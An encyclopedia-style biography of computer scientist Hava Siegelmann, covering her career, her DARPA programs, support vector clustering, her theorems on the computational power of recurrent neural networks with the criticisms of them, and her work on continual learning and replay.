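# Hava Siegelmann: career and research

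## Education, posts, collaborators and honors

Hava Siegelmann is a computer scientist and Provost Professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass Amherst), where she directs the Biologically Inspired Neural and Dynamical Systems (BINDS) Laboratory. In the early 1990s she and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag worked out what neural networks can compute. From 2016 she ran research programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. One program was on AI systems that keep learning while in use, and another was on defending AI systems against attempts to fool them.

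A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units, each of which computes a simple function of the signals it receives and passes the result to other units. A number called a weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. In her doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Siegelmann (1993) distinguished two ways of wiring the units. In a feedforward network, signals pass through a series of layers in one direction, so the number of layers limits how long a computation can last, and the network has no long-term memory. In a recurrent network, units feed back into one another, so the network's state carries over between steps and serves as memory. In practice, a training algorithm runs the network repeatedly over a large set of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are right.

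A DARPA program manager conceives a research program, picks the university and industry teams to carry it out, and steers them. The job is temporary, and Siegelmann did it on leave from her university. In a 2020 interview with Federal News Network, she said that a manager has support staff, most of them already in place, and trains them in new ideas much as a professor trains a laboratory.

### Education

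Siegelmann finished school in Haifa in 1980. She began a computer science degree at the Technion, in the same city, in 1984 and received her BA in 1988. She received her master's degree from the Hebrew University in Jerusalem in 1992 and her PhD from Rutgers University in New Jersey in 1993. According to her thesis, she started the master's in 1988 and was still working on it when she began the doctorate in 1990. She also spent a summer at a telecommunications laboratory in Helsinki, worked as a research associate at Syracuse University in 1989, and spent the summers of 1991 and 1992 at NEC Research in Princeton.

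UMass Amherst's *Honors and Recognitions* and bepress' *About Hava Siegelmann*, a profile on an academic publishing platform, both date her State of Israel medal for the best undergraduate to 1984. This is puzzling because she started her undergraduate studies that year.

Her first publications were mostly about databases. In 1991 she published with B. R. Badrinath on answering database queries, and with Ophir Frieder on using a genetic algorithm (a search method that combines and selects candidate solutions) to decide where a multiprocessor machine should store its documents. Her first paper with Sontag, her doctoral supervisor, came out the same year. According to BINDS Lab's *Publications*, a paper the two gave at a control theory conference in December 1992 won the best student paper prize.

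Siegelmann's thesis is a general theory of recurrent networks, which she sorted by the kind of number they use as weights. Only networks whose weights may be arbitrary real numbers can do more than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an unbounded tape. Some short biographies describe the thesis as a work on hypercomputation, meaning computation beyond any Turing machine, but that description fits only part of it. Other chapters cover a programming language that compiles into a network, limits on the precision of the units, and estimates of how large a network must be to recognize a given simple language. Siegelmann did note the connection with hypercomputation, and remarked that the work offered "a possible answer to Penrose's challenge", referring to the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that the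 standard model of computing cannot account for biological intelligence.

The thesis covers learning in much less depth. In its closing list of open problems, Siegelmann called for learning algorithms and design procedures that would use the power of these networks. She spent much of her later career on that problem.

### The Technion and UMass Amherst

From 1994 to 1997 Siegelmann held an Alon Fellowship, which covered her full salary. Israel's national committee for higher education awarded the fellowship to 18 researchers a year. She was back at the Technion by 1996, when *Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata* (Siegelmann, 1996) listed her address as Information Systems Engineering, in the Faculty of Industrial Engineering and Management. Her rank, according to bepress, was assistant professor. She may have started in 1994, when the fellowship began.

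The end date of her Technion post is harder to determine. Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* lists three theses she supervised: a master's thesis by Alexander Roitershtein (1999) and doctoral theses by Asa Ben-Hur (2001) and Gil Hupert-Graff (2005). The 2005 thesis does not prove that she was still on the faculty that year, since supervisors often continue supervising existing students after moving elsewhere.

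Her official biographies, UMass Amherst's profile *Hava Siegelmann* and the staff biography that DARPA published, also do not give the year she moved to Massachusetts or the year the BINDS lab was founded. Both events had happened by 2014, when *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Siegelmann, 2014) listed the lab's name and the university's address under hers. They may well have happened much earlier. In 2020 she told Federal News Network that she had directed the lab "for the last many years".

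Birkhäuser published her book *Neural Networks and Analog Computation: Beyond the Turing Limit* in December 1998. She has been a visiting professor at MIT, Harvard, the Weizmann Institute in Israel, ETH in Zurich, the Salk Institute in California, the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley and the Newton Institute in Cambridge, England. Her profiles list these posts without years, so they don't show whether each was a term's residence or a short visit.

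### DARPA, and the return to Massachusetts

Siegelmann joined DARPA in July 2016. She began in the Microsystems Technology Office (MTO), which deals with hardware, and moved to the Information Innovation Office (I2O) after about two years. The largest program she created was Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), on systems that keep learning while in use. Although the work was mostly software, she started it in the hardware office because, she explained, her team already had in mind the new kind of chip such systems would need. A second program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), dealt with attacks on AI.

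She also had several smaller programs. One, on secure collaborative learning, was meant to let organizations pool what their AI systems learn without revealing private data. Another, on reverse engineering of deceptions, aimed to identify attackers from their attacks. When UMass Amherst announced her medal in 2020, it also listed a system that gives patients insulin and dextrose to keep their blood sugar at a safe level, and sensors that identify dangerous chemicals from a distance. A later *Speaker Bio* from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee described GARD and the programs on secure learning and reverse engineering as still active after she had left.

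Accounts differ on how long she stayed. In 2020 a Federal News Network interviewer said three years, and she did not correct him, while UMass Amherst lists a four-year term. Four years fits the other dates better, because she arrived in July 2016 and was just returning to her professorship at the time of the interview.

Back at UMass Amherst, she resumed directing the lab. She said in the same interview that she had also consulted for major technology companies for years, which the university allows. It is unclear whether, as of late 2026, she still holds a post at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Her bepress profile lists her as adjunct professor and senior research adviser there and marks the position "Present", but the latest dated entry in the profile is from 2022. When UMass Amherst announced new results of hers in June 2026, it mentioned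 only her professorship there. This is weak evidence that she has left MBZUAI, since universities seldom advertise a professor's second employer.

UMass Amherst's announcement, *Next-Gen AI Can Learn Continuously*, presented Asynchronous Neural Turing networks (ANT), a design that Siegelmann and her team published in *Nature Communications*. The trade press covered it on June 9, including iTech Post in *New ANT AI Architecture Delivers Breakthrough AI Energy Efficiency With Continuous Learning* (2026). In an ordinary deep network, all the units update together on a common clock, whatever the task. An ANT network updates only the units that a given step needs, while keeping the smooth mathematics that makes deep networks easy to train. The university put the possible energy saving at "orders of magnitude" but gave no measurement, and Siegelmann said only that ANT can match the power of conventional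 systems "in principle". The US National Science Foundation and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work.

She also campaigns publicly against antisemitism in universities. Technion's *On Lifelong Learning*, the page for an alumni podcast, presents this as a growing part of her professional life. Metacast's *On Lifelong Learning* (2024) dates the podcast to December 30, 2024.

### Collaborators

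Siegelmann has published with well over a hundred people. The table lists the collaborators most important to her main lines of work, with the years of their joint papers as given in the lab's publication list.

| Collaborator | Joint papers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Eduardo Sontag | 1991–1995 | What recurrent networks can compute; how hard it is to train a network |
| C. Lee Giles | 1992–1997 | Network size needed to recognize simple languages; a class of recurrent networks called NARX |
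| José Balcázar and Ricard Gavaldà | 1993–1997 | How a network's power depends on the information content of its weights |
| Joe Kilian | 1993–1996 | The power of networks whose units respond along a smooth S-shaped curve |
| Shmuel Fishman and Asa Ben-Hur | 1997–2004 | Computation by physical systems that change continuously in time |
| Leon Glass | 2001–2010 | Computation and dynamics in gene networks |
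| M. M. Olsen | 2006–2013 | Programmed cell death, in artificial life and in models of tumors |
| Jérémie Cabessa | 2012–2014 | The power of recurrent networks that interact with their surroundings or change over time |
| Patrick Taylor | 2015–2021 | Brain connectivity and the activity of groups of nerve cells; eye tracking as a memory aid |
| Robert Kozma | 2015–2019 | Networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, as nerve cells do |
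| Edward Rietman | 2017–2025 | Thermodynamics of protein networks in disease; later, learning by groups of agents |
| Terrence Sejnowski | 2020–2024 | Memory and control in brains and artificial networks |
| Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias | 2020 | Replay, a way to keep a network from losing earlier skills |

Siegelmann collaborated at first mostly with people who prove theorems about computation, and later mostly with neuroscientists and biologists. Ben-Hur, who worked with her during the transition, wrote his doctorate under her at the Technion on computation as a dynamical process. In the same years he helped develop the clustering method that became her best-known practical contribution.

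Among the lab's more permanent staff, BINDS Lab's *Team Members* lists Rietman as a senior research scientist and Taylor and Hananel Hazan as former postdoctoral researchers. Hazan led the 2018 paper on BindsNET, a software library for simulating networks that communicate in pulses. Two of the graduate students on the same page, Devdhar Patel and Arjun Karuvally, have written several recent papers with Siegelmann, Patel on how often a controller needs to make decisions and Karuvally on how recurrent networks store sequences.

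### Support vector clustering

Clustering means sorting data into groups that nobody has labeled beforehand. Ben-Hur, the physicist David Horn, Siegelmann and Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of the theory behind support vector machines, presented a clustering method at a conference in Barcelona in September 2000 and published the full account in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2001. The method draws a single sphere around the data in a different space, then finds the shape of that sphere in the original space.

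The method starts by measuring how similar two data points $x$ and $y$ are with a Gaussian kernel,

$$K(x,y)=e^{-q\lVert x-y\rVert^{2}}.$$

This equals 1 when the points coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $q$. The kernel acts as if each point $x$ had an image $\Phi(x)$ in an infinite-dimensional space, with $K(x,y)$ as the inner product of $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(y)$. Nobody has to compute the images, because every later step needs only values of $K$.

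In the new space one then looks for the smallest sphere that encloses the images of all the data points $x_1,\dots,x_N$. With center $a$ and radius $R$, the task is to make $R^{2}+C\sum_j \xi_j$ as small as possible subject to

$$\lVert \Phi(x_j)-a\rVert^{2}\le R^{2}+\xi_j,\qquad \xi_j\ge 0.$$

The terms $\xi_j$ allow a few outliers to stay outside the sphere, and $C$ sets the penalty for them. In the solution, the center is a weighted average of the images, $a=\sum_j\beta_j\Phi(x_j)$, where the coefficients $\beta_j$ are at least zero and add up to 1. Points strictly inside the sphere have a coefficient of zero, so they don't affect its position. The points with positive coefficients, which lie on the sphere or outside it, are the support vectors that give the method its name.

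Now take any location $x$ in the original space and ask how far its image lies from the center. The answer is

$$R^{2}(x)=1-2\sum_j\beta_jK(x_j,x)+\sum_{i,j}\beta_i\beta_jK(x_i,x_j).$$

The locations where $R(x)$ equals the sphere's radius form a contour, like a height line on a map. The sphere is connected in the new space, but its contour in the original space can split into several closed curves, each enclosing one cluster. To decide whether two data points belong together, the program checks whether $R(x)$ exceeds the radius anywhere on the straight line between them. If it doesn't, the program links the two points. Points joined by a chain of links form a cluster.

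Two points at a distance $d$ are enough to show this. If no outliers are allowed, symmetry gives each point a coefficient of one half. Putting the midpoint into the formula shows that the line between the points stays inside the contour as long as $qd^{2}$ is below about 2.44. Points one unit apart therefore form one cluster at $q=2$ and two at $q=3$. Larger data sets break up in the same way as $q$ increases, so raising $q$ step by step gives finer and finer groupings.

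The user does not have to specify the number of clusters in advance, and the clusters can have any shape, whereas many simpler methods assume round ones. But the user has to choose $q$ and $C$, and the plain version is slow on large datasets because the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of data points.

DARPA called support vector clustering one of the most widely used clustering algorithms in industry, and UMass Amherst and bepress make similar claims, but none of them gives figures for its use. The university's profile calls Siegelmann a "co-inventor" of the algorithm.

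### Brain research

In 2006 Siegelmann published two papers on the body's daily clock. One, with Tanya Leise, models the clock as a system of several stages, and the other, with W. Bush, covers how networks of rhythmic nerve cells synchronize. Press reports that September presented the research as an explanation of jet lag. A 2015 paper with Taylor and two colleagues examined how connections between regions of the human cortex relate to abstraction. Her biographies state the result more strongly than the paper's title does. ORNL, for instance, credits her with "identifying brain structure that leads to abstract thoughts", while the title describes hierarchical aggregation, the gathering of signals from level to level, as "an organizational principle" of cortical networks and their functions.

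### Honors

The BRAIN Initiative, a US research effort that began under President Obama, gave Siegelmann an award in 2015 for studying how energy limits shape brain activity. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health supported the award. In 2016 she received the Donald O. Hebb Award of the International Neural Network Society (INNS) for her "contribution to biological learning".

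The IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, made her a fellow in 2017 according to bepress and in 2018 according to the bibliography site csauthors.net. The latter's page, *Hava T. Siegelmann*, gives the reason as "For contributions to neural computation". The IEEE elects fellows late in the year and their fellowships begin the next January, which would explain the different dates. She was a distinguished lecturer of the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society from 2017 to 2019.

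DARPA awarded her the Meritorious Public Service Medal in 2020, but sources rank it differently. A Federal News Network interviewer called it the Defense Department's highest civilian honor, UMass Amherst called it the third-highest honor that the Department of the Army can give a private citizen, and the Technion called it "one of the highest". The UMass description is preferable because it is exact and comes from the award announcement, which quotes the citation. The interviewer was introducing a question about how it felt to receive the medal.

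In 2022 the International Neural Network Society elected Siegelmann a fellow. She was the first woman to become one, according to UMass Amherst's *Siegelmann Named 2022 International Neural Network Society Fellow*. She had served on the society's board of governors from 2012 to 2020 and been the founding chair of its women's chapter.

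## What recurrent neural networks can compute

Siegelmann's best-known work is about which problems a recurrent network could solve if training and building it were no obstacle. She and Sontag proved that networks whose weights are rational numbers can compute everything a Turing machine can, and that networks whose weights may be any real number can, in theory, compute more. Both theorems are correct. Researchers still build on the first, but they dispute whether the second has any bearing on real brains or machines.

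### Turing machines and universality

A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states, an unbounded tape divided into cells that hold one symbol each, and a head positioned over one of the cells. At each step it looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the next state, the symbol to write, and the direction to move the head by one cell. Any algorithm that runs on an ordinary computer can also run on some Turing machine. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine, together with an input, and produces the same output that machine would. A system is Turing universal if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

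Some problems are beyond every Turing machine. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops.

In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how to build logic gates from neurons that are either on or off. A fixed number of such neurons can be in only finitely many states, so a network of them is a finite automaton, which is roughly a Turing machine without the tape. It can check whether a string has an even number of 1s, but not whether it has as many 1s as 0s, because the count can outgrow any fixed memory. A network with a fixed number of neurons can compute more only if each neuron holds a value that varies continuously.

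Jordan Pollack had designed a universal network of this kind in his 1987 doctoral thesis, but it relied on multiplying signals together. He conjectured that the multiplication was necessary. Most people in the area felt the same, according to Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, who proved that it was not. Their units only add up weighted signals and clip the result:

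$$x_i(t+1)=s\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+\sum_k v_{ik}\,u_k(t)+c_i\Big).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the value of unit $i$ at step $t$, the $u_k$ are outside inputs, and the weights $w_{ij}$, $v_{ik}$ and constants $c_i$ are fixed fractions. The function $s$ turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, and leaves values in between unchanged.

### Storing a tape in two numbers

A stack is a pile of symbols that can grow or shrink only at the top. Two stacks can replace a tape if one holds the symbols to the left of the head and the other holds the rest. To move the head, the machine takes the top symbol off one stack and puts it on the other.

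Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, stored a whole stack in the value of one unit. If the bits from the top down are $b_1, b_2, \dots$, the stored value is

$$q=\sum_i \frac{2b_i+1}{4^i}.$$

The number $q$ encodes the stack in base 4, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The stack (1, 0) becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the top bit, the network computes $s(4q-2)$, which here is $s(5/4)=1$. To pop that bit, it computes $4q-3$, which gives 1/4, the code for the stack (0). To push a 1 back on, it adds 3 and divides by 4, which gives 13/16 again. An empty stack has the value 0, and $s(4q)$ is 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other.

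The digits 1 and 3 leave gaps between the possible values of $q$, which is below 1/2 when the top bit is 0 and at least 3/4 when it is 1. A unit whose output rises from 0 to 1 between 1/2 and 3/4 can therefore read the bit. In ordinary binary, a stack with 1 on top can have almost the same value as a stack with 0 on top, and no continuous function could reliably tell them apart.

The network must also pop a stack in some situations and leave it alone in others. Clipping makes this possible without Pollack's multiplications, which seemed unavoidable here because the obvious method is to multiply the stack's value $q$ by a control signal $c$ that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The expression $s(q+c-1)$ gives the same result, since it equals $q$ when $c$ is 1, and 0 when $c$ is 0.

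With this design, the network takes four steps for each step of the Turing machine. The 1991 network stored each stack as a plain count, which Siegelmann and Sontag later noted made the slowdown exponential. The number of units also fell, from a rough bound of 100,000 in 1991 to 1,058 in 1992 and 886 in the full journal version of 1995. They called the 1992 figure "very conservative". It comes from the formula $12m+50$, where $m$ is the number of states in a two-stack universal machine, which they put at 84.

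Later networks are much smaller, though the counts are not strictly comparable. Chung and Siegelmann, in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), reduced the count to 40 units by simulating a small universal Turing machine with 6 states and 4 symbols. That machine may need on the order of $T^6$ steps to do what another machine does in $T$. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) gives a network of 11 units, but these multiply signals, as Pollack's did.

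The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and Siegelmann and Sontag explicitly set training aside. A programmer can instead write the weights directly. Bates's *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) presents software that turns the description of a Turing machine into a network that simulates it exactly, without training. One of the software's two designs is based on Siegelmann and Sontag's 1995 paper.

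Universality also makes networks hard to analyze. Siegelmann and Sontag pointed out that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a given unit will ever reach the value 0, or whether a network will ever settle into a fixed state, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Both questions are decidable for networks of on-off neurons, which have only finitely many states to check.

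The clipped line $s$ is simpler than the sigmoid, the smooth S-shaped curve that was common in practice at the time. *On the power of sigmoid neural networks* (Kilian and Siegelmann, 1993) extended universality to the sigmoid. Sigmoid units never output exactly 0 or 1, so small errors enter the stored data at every step. Kilian and Siegelmann solved this with a machine controlled by alarm clocks, which stores information in the timing of the alarms. The machine is inactive most of the time, which lets its switches drift back toward their proper values. This construction makes the computation exponentially slower.

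### Beyond the Turing machine

In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Siegelmann and Sontag proved that the problems recurrent networks with real weights can decide in polynomial time are exactly those in the class P/poly. Siegelmann calls this super-Turing computation, and she presented it to a wider audience in *Science* in 1995 and in her 1998 book.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can decide in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$. P/poly is the class of problems it can decide in polynomial time when it also gets a string of advice. The advice may depend on $n$ but not on the particular input, and its length may grow only polynomially in $n$. The advice need not be computable.

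P/poly includes uncomputable problems. Suppose we number all pairs of a program and an input, and let $h_n$ be 1 if the program in the $n$th pair halts on its input and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to output $h_n$ when given a string of $n$ 1s. There is only one such string of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough to solve the problem, which puts it in P/poly. No Turing machine can solve it, because that would solve the halting problem.

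The stack code shows how a network could do the same. Let one weight be

$$r=\sum_{n}\frac{2h_n+1}{4^n}.$$

The real number $r$ lies between 0 and 1 and encodes an infinite stack containing the answer to every halting question. To answer the $n$th question, the network loads $r$ into a unit, pops the stack $n-1$ times, and reads the top. The general proof similarly uses base 9 to pack an infinite list of logic circuits, one for each input length, into a single weight. A 16-unit subnetwork extracts the right circuit, and a larger subnetwork runs it. Every other weight in the network can be a rational number.

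Given exponential time, a network can decide any yes-or-no problem about strings, since one weight can hold a complete table of answers. In polynomial time, even these "super-Turing" networks probably can't solve the hard search problems known as NP-complete. If they could, a hierarchy of complexity classes that most researchers believe to be infinite would collapse to its second level.

Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that using units that multiply their inputs, or a wide range of other response curves, adds no power to the networks beyond a polynomial speedup. They then proposed that no reasonable analog computer can do more than their networks, apart from a polynomial speedup. Analog computers work with continuous quantities instead of digits.

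### Objections and replies

The construction needs a weight that can be any real number, an infinite amount of advice stored in that weight, and a way to read the advice out, and critics have attacked all three requirements.

The logician Martin Davis made the most basic objection in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004). He argued that it is no surprise that a network produces uncomputable answers if one of its weights is an uncomputable number. To set the weight $r$ above, someone would already have to know the answers to all the halting questions. *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, raises a related doubt about "unrestricted appeals to real numbers".

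Siegelmann's own work partly supports Davis. In her thesis, she found that a network's power depends on the kind of number it uses as weights. Networks with whole-number weights are the least powerful, equivalent to finite automata. In *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) then described an infinite series of levels between networks with fractional weights and those with arbitrary real weights. A network's level depends on how much information its weights contain, which is close to Davis's point that the extra power comes from the weights.

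Siegelmann and Sontag had anticipated the complaint that no engineer could install $r$. They replied that nature sets the weights. The behavior of a mass on a spring depends on stiffness and friction, and these constants may be real numbers that no program can compute. This is a fair answer, but the constant would also have to contain useful advice. A real number picked at random is almost certainly uncomputable, and almost certainly useless for solving the halting problem or any other particular uncomputable problem. Nothing suggests that springs or neurons contain the numbers the construction needs.

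Davis went further, arguing that the success of modern computers makes any more general kind of computation "extremely doubtful". *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* rejects this, arguing partly that it is very hard to prove hypercomputation impossible. That is true, but the lack of such a proof is not evidence that any physical system performs hypercomputation.

The second objection is that no physical quantity is known to infinitely many digits, and it may not even make sense to say that one has them. Siegelmann and Sontag replied with a theorem that a computation of $T$ steps needs at most a constant times $T$ bits of precision. Each step can magnify an existing error by at most a fixed factor, so an error that starts exponentially small in $T$ stays harmless until step $T$.

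This shows that no single computation needs infinite precision, but the precision it does need can be far beyond any physical measurement. Every pop multiplies errors by 4, so to read the hundredth bit stored in $r$, the network needs $r$ to within about one part in $10^{60}$. The theorem also supports Davis's argument. Over any fixed number of steps, a network whose weights are ordinary fractions behaves exactly like the one with real weights, so no finite experiment could show that a device was super-Turing. As $T$ grows, the network needs more correct digits, and these digits serve as the advice.

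Noise is the third problem, and it affects the first result too. Kilian and Siegelmann called their universal network "exquisitely sensitive" to noise and rounding errors. With the stack code, an error of one part in a billion makes the stack's contents unreadable after about 15 pops. Siegelmann and Sontag claimed only a "weak" robustness for their networks, meaning that for any given running time a small enough error is harmless, but longer runs require smaller errors.

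In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that any amount of noise reduces analog computers to finite automata if it disturbs the units at every step and doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. Eduardo Sontag, who had proved the original theorems with Siegelmann, later showed with Maass that a network with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise can't even recognize the strings that begin with 0. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so over a long enough input it will erase even a single remembered bit.

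Siegelmann has offered two ways around these problems. One is a network with fractional weights and a biased coin, which she describes on UMass Amherst's *Super-Turing Computation* page. The coin comes up 1 with probability $p$, a real number that no unit receives directly. The network can estimate $p$ by counting tosses, but each further binary digit takes about four times as many tosses. In polynomial time it can determine only a few digits, so its power falls between P and P/poly. The design doesn't need infinitely precise units, but it still needs an uncomputable $p$, so Davis's objection now applies to the coin. A fair coin would not take the network beyond a Turing machine.

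The other way to exceed the power of a Turing machine is to let the weights change while the network runs. Cabessa and Siegelmann proved that a network with rational weights becomes super-Turing even if each changing weight only switches between two values, such as 0 and 1. No unit has to start with an infinitely long number. They acknowledged that this works only if the switching pattern is uncomputable. A weight that follows the sequence $h_1, h_2, \dots$ over time supplies the same advice as $r$, one bit at a time. They argued that such patterns are likely in nature, where no program controls the environment and quantum events are random. But as with the spring constants, a random pattern can be uncomputable and still need not contain useful information. They also found that analog noise reduces the computational power of these networks, just as it does for networks with fixed weights.

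Cabessa later studied networks that also exchange signals with their surroundings while computing. *Symbolic Modeling of Asynchronous Neural Dynamics* summarizes the finding that networks that evolve and interact can be super-Turing with rational or real weights. Interaction makes the model more like an animal in its environment, but it doesn't explain where the uncomputable information would come from.

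In 1994, Siegelmann and Sontag wrote that their work was perhaps "not at all relevant" to how thought arises from neurons, since neurons are usually considered imprecise. They also suggested that the limits on precision might lie only in what an observer can measure. By 2014, Cabessa and Siegelmann argued that the super-Turing model was a natural fit for brain-like computation. No experiment accounts for this change in tone. They had added a theorem about changing weights, which rests on an assumption about nature that nobody has confirmed.

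### Fixed precision and no common clock

Siegelmann's later universality results remove some of the first theorem's unrealistic assumptions. The original network has a fixed number of units but stores the tape in values that need more and more digits. Each symbol takes two bits, so a standard 64-bit floating-point number, which has 53 bits of precision, can hold a stack of only about 26 symbols.

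Chung and Siegelmann fixed the precision and let the memory grow instead. Their network has 54 units and two memory modules, one for each half of the tape. Each module is a stack of additional neurons, each holding a limited number of symbols. The part of the tape near the head stays in the main network. When that part fills up, the network pushes a block of symbols onto the module as a new neuron, and when that part runs empty, the network pops a block back. Neurons deep in the stack don't change, so they require no computation. The simulation takes time proportional to the original Turing machine's, however large the memory becomes.

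A recurrent network that can keep adding neurons is universal in the same sense as a computer with an endless supply of extra disks. Any actual machine, including a laptop, falls short of this because its memory is finite. The super-Turing theorem has no similar remedy, because extra neurons can store whatever a network has computed but can't supply uncomputable advice.

All these networks update every unit at the same moment. Without this synchrony, a unit that pops a stack by computing $4q-3$ could lose a symbol by updating twice before its neighbors updated once. "Turing universal neural networks do not require global clocks", published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, describes ANT, the asynchronous design from Siegelmann's lab. It shows that networks can be Turing universal even when only one randomly chosen neuron updates at each step. UMass Amherst quotes Siegelmann as saying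 the team found design principles that preserve information during such updates.

*Inertial Asynchronous Computation*, a separate work from July 2026, describes a network that computes without a global clock. Each cell stores its current and previous values, so a neighbor that is one step behind can still read the value it needs. Each cell also tracks its own phase and waits whenever it would get more than one step ahead of its neighbors. With these additions, the network exactly reproduces Rule 110, a simple grid computation known to be universal, whatever the order of updates. The design still involves some timekeeping, because a local clock in each cell replaces the global one.

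The university claims that ANT can save energy by orders of magnitude. A universality theorem can't establish this, because it is about what a network can compute, not how much energy the computation uses. Removing the clock alone would not save that much. According to *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems*, distributing the clock signal takes 20–45% of the power of a modern synchronous chip, so eliminating it would save less than half.

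The rest would have to come from doing fewer updates, and random updating doesn't guarantee that. In a network of 1,000 neurons, updating every neuron at least once takes about 7,500 random picks on average, compared with 1,000 updates in one synchronized step. Large savings are possible only if most neurons don't need updating most of the time. That may well be true for many tasks, but it needs measuring on real hardware and real problems.

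There is even less evidence on learning. The university wrote in its headline that next-generation AI "can learn continuously", but according to the announcement, the team is still working to expand ANT's capacity for continual, real-time learning.

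## Lifelong learning: systems that keep learning in use

Since she joined DARPA, Siegelmann's main subject has been lifelong learning, also called continual learning, which ANT still lacks. A system with this ability keeps learning while in use, without losing earlier skills. Siegelmann told Federal News Network that an AI system is "frozen" once it goes into use. Training has ended, so its weights no longer change and further experience doesn't improve it.

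In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into three conditions when they evaluated the results of L2M, Siegelmann's DARPA program on lifelong learning. A lifelong learning system must keep learning from a changing stream of tasks. What it learns on one task must help it with others, old and new. It must also be able to continue indefinitely with limited memory and computing time.

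More common ways of updating an AI system don't meet these conditions. In periodic retraining, engineers train the system again on a larger dataset and put it back into use with fixed weights. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a trained network to a particular purpose. It changes the weights, but a developer decides when, and the network may lose earlier skills. A language model can also use new information in its prompt, such as a document or notes from an earlier conversation. This doesn't change the weights, so the information has no effect once it is no longer in the prompt.

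### Catastrophic forgetting

The main obstacle to lifelong learning is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a neural network is trained on something new. It can happen even in a network with two weights and the output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Suppose task A is to output 2 for the input (1, 1). Starting from zero, training raises both weights equally until each is 1. Task B is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only $w_1$ affects this output, so training raises it from 1 to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The network has learned B, but its answer on A is now 4 instead of 2.

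The network had room for both tasks, since the weights 3 and −1 solve A and B together. Training that alternates between the tasks finds these weights. Large networks forget for the same reason. *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines* (Kudithipudi, Aguilar-Simon and colleagues, 2022), which Siegelmann co-wrote, attributes forgetting to the overwriting of memory, not a shortage of it.

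One remedy is to penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Two well-known methods, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI), add a term of this form to the error that training tries to reduce:

$$\lambda\sum_i \Omega_i\,(w_i-w_i^{*})^2.$$

Here $w_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the earlier tasks, $\Omega_i$ is an estimate of how much that weight mattered to them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, both weights matter equally to A. If $\lambda$ and both $\Omega_i$ are 1 and the error on B is squared, training on B ends with the weights 2 and 1. The network then outputs 3 on A and 2 on B, which are both wrong. With a stronger penalty, the network would retain more of A and learn less of B. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma.

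Another remedy is replay, training on examples of the old task alongside the new ones. In the two-weight network, this leads to the correct solution, 3 and −1. The simplest way is to store old examples, but the store keeps growing, and privacy rules may forbid it. Generative replay instead trains a second network to produce imitations of the old examples.

### Brain-inspired replay

Siegelmann's main technical contribution on forgetting is an improved form of generative replay. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias tested it on image recognition in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (2020). They distinguished two ways to set up such a test. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and later cows from horses. In task-incremental learning, the tester reveals which pair an image belongs to, so the network only has to choose within that pair. In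 class-incremental learning, the network must also tell a cat from a cow, although it never saw the two together in training.

In one experiment, the network learned the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset two at a time. Van de Ven and colleagues compared standard generative replay with EWC, SI and learning without forgetting, which also trains the network on new images labeled with the old network's answers. In the task-incremental version, where the tester reveals which pair each digit belongs to, they also tested context-dependent gating. This method needs to know the pair because it switches off a different random set of units for each one. All the methods worked in this version. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, only generative replay succeeded.

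Replaying just one generated image for every 128 new ones still beat every method without replay, and poor-quality images reduced accuracy only moderately. The researchers suggested that replay works better here because it preserves the network's answers, while EWC and SI preserve its weights. The two-weight network behaves the same way.

Standard generative replay failed on harder problems. In one test, each of 100 tasks scrambled the pixels of the digits in a different way, and accuracy fell rapidly after about 15 tasks. In another, the network learned CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, ten categories at a time, and the generated photographs were too poor to prevent forgetting.

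Van de Ven and colleagues then redesigned the method, basing most of the changes on how the brain is thought to replay memories. They merged the generator into the main network by adding feedback connections from the upper layers back toward the input. They gave each class its own region of the network's internal code, so the network could generate examples of a chosen class. They also switched off a different set of units for each class being generated.

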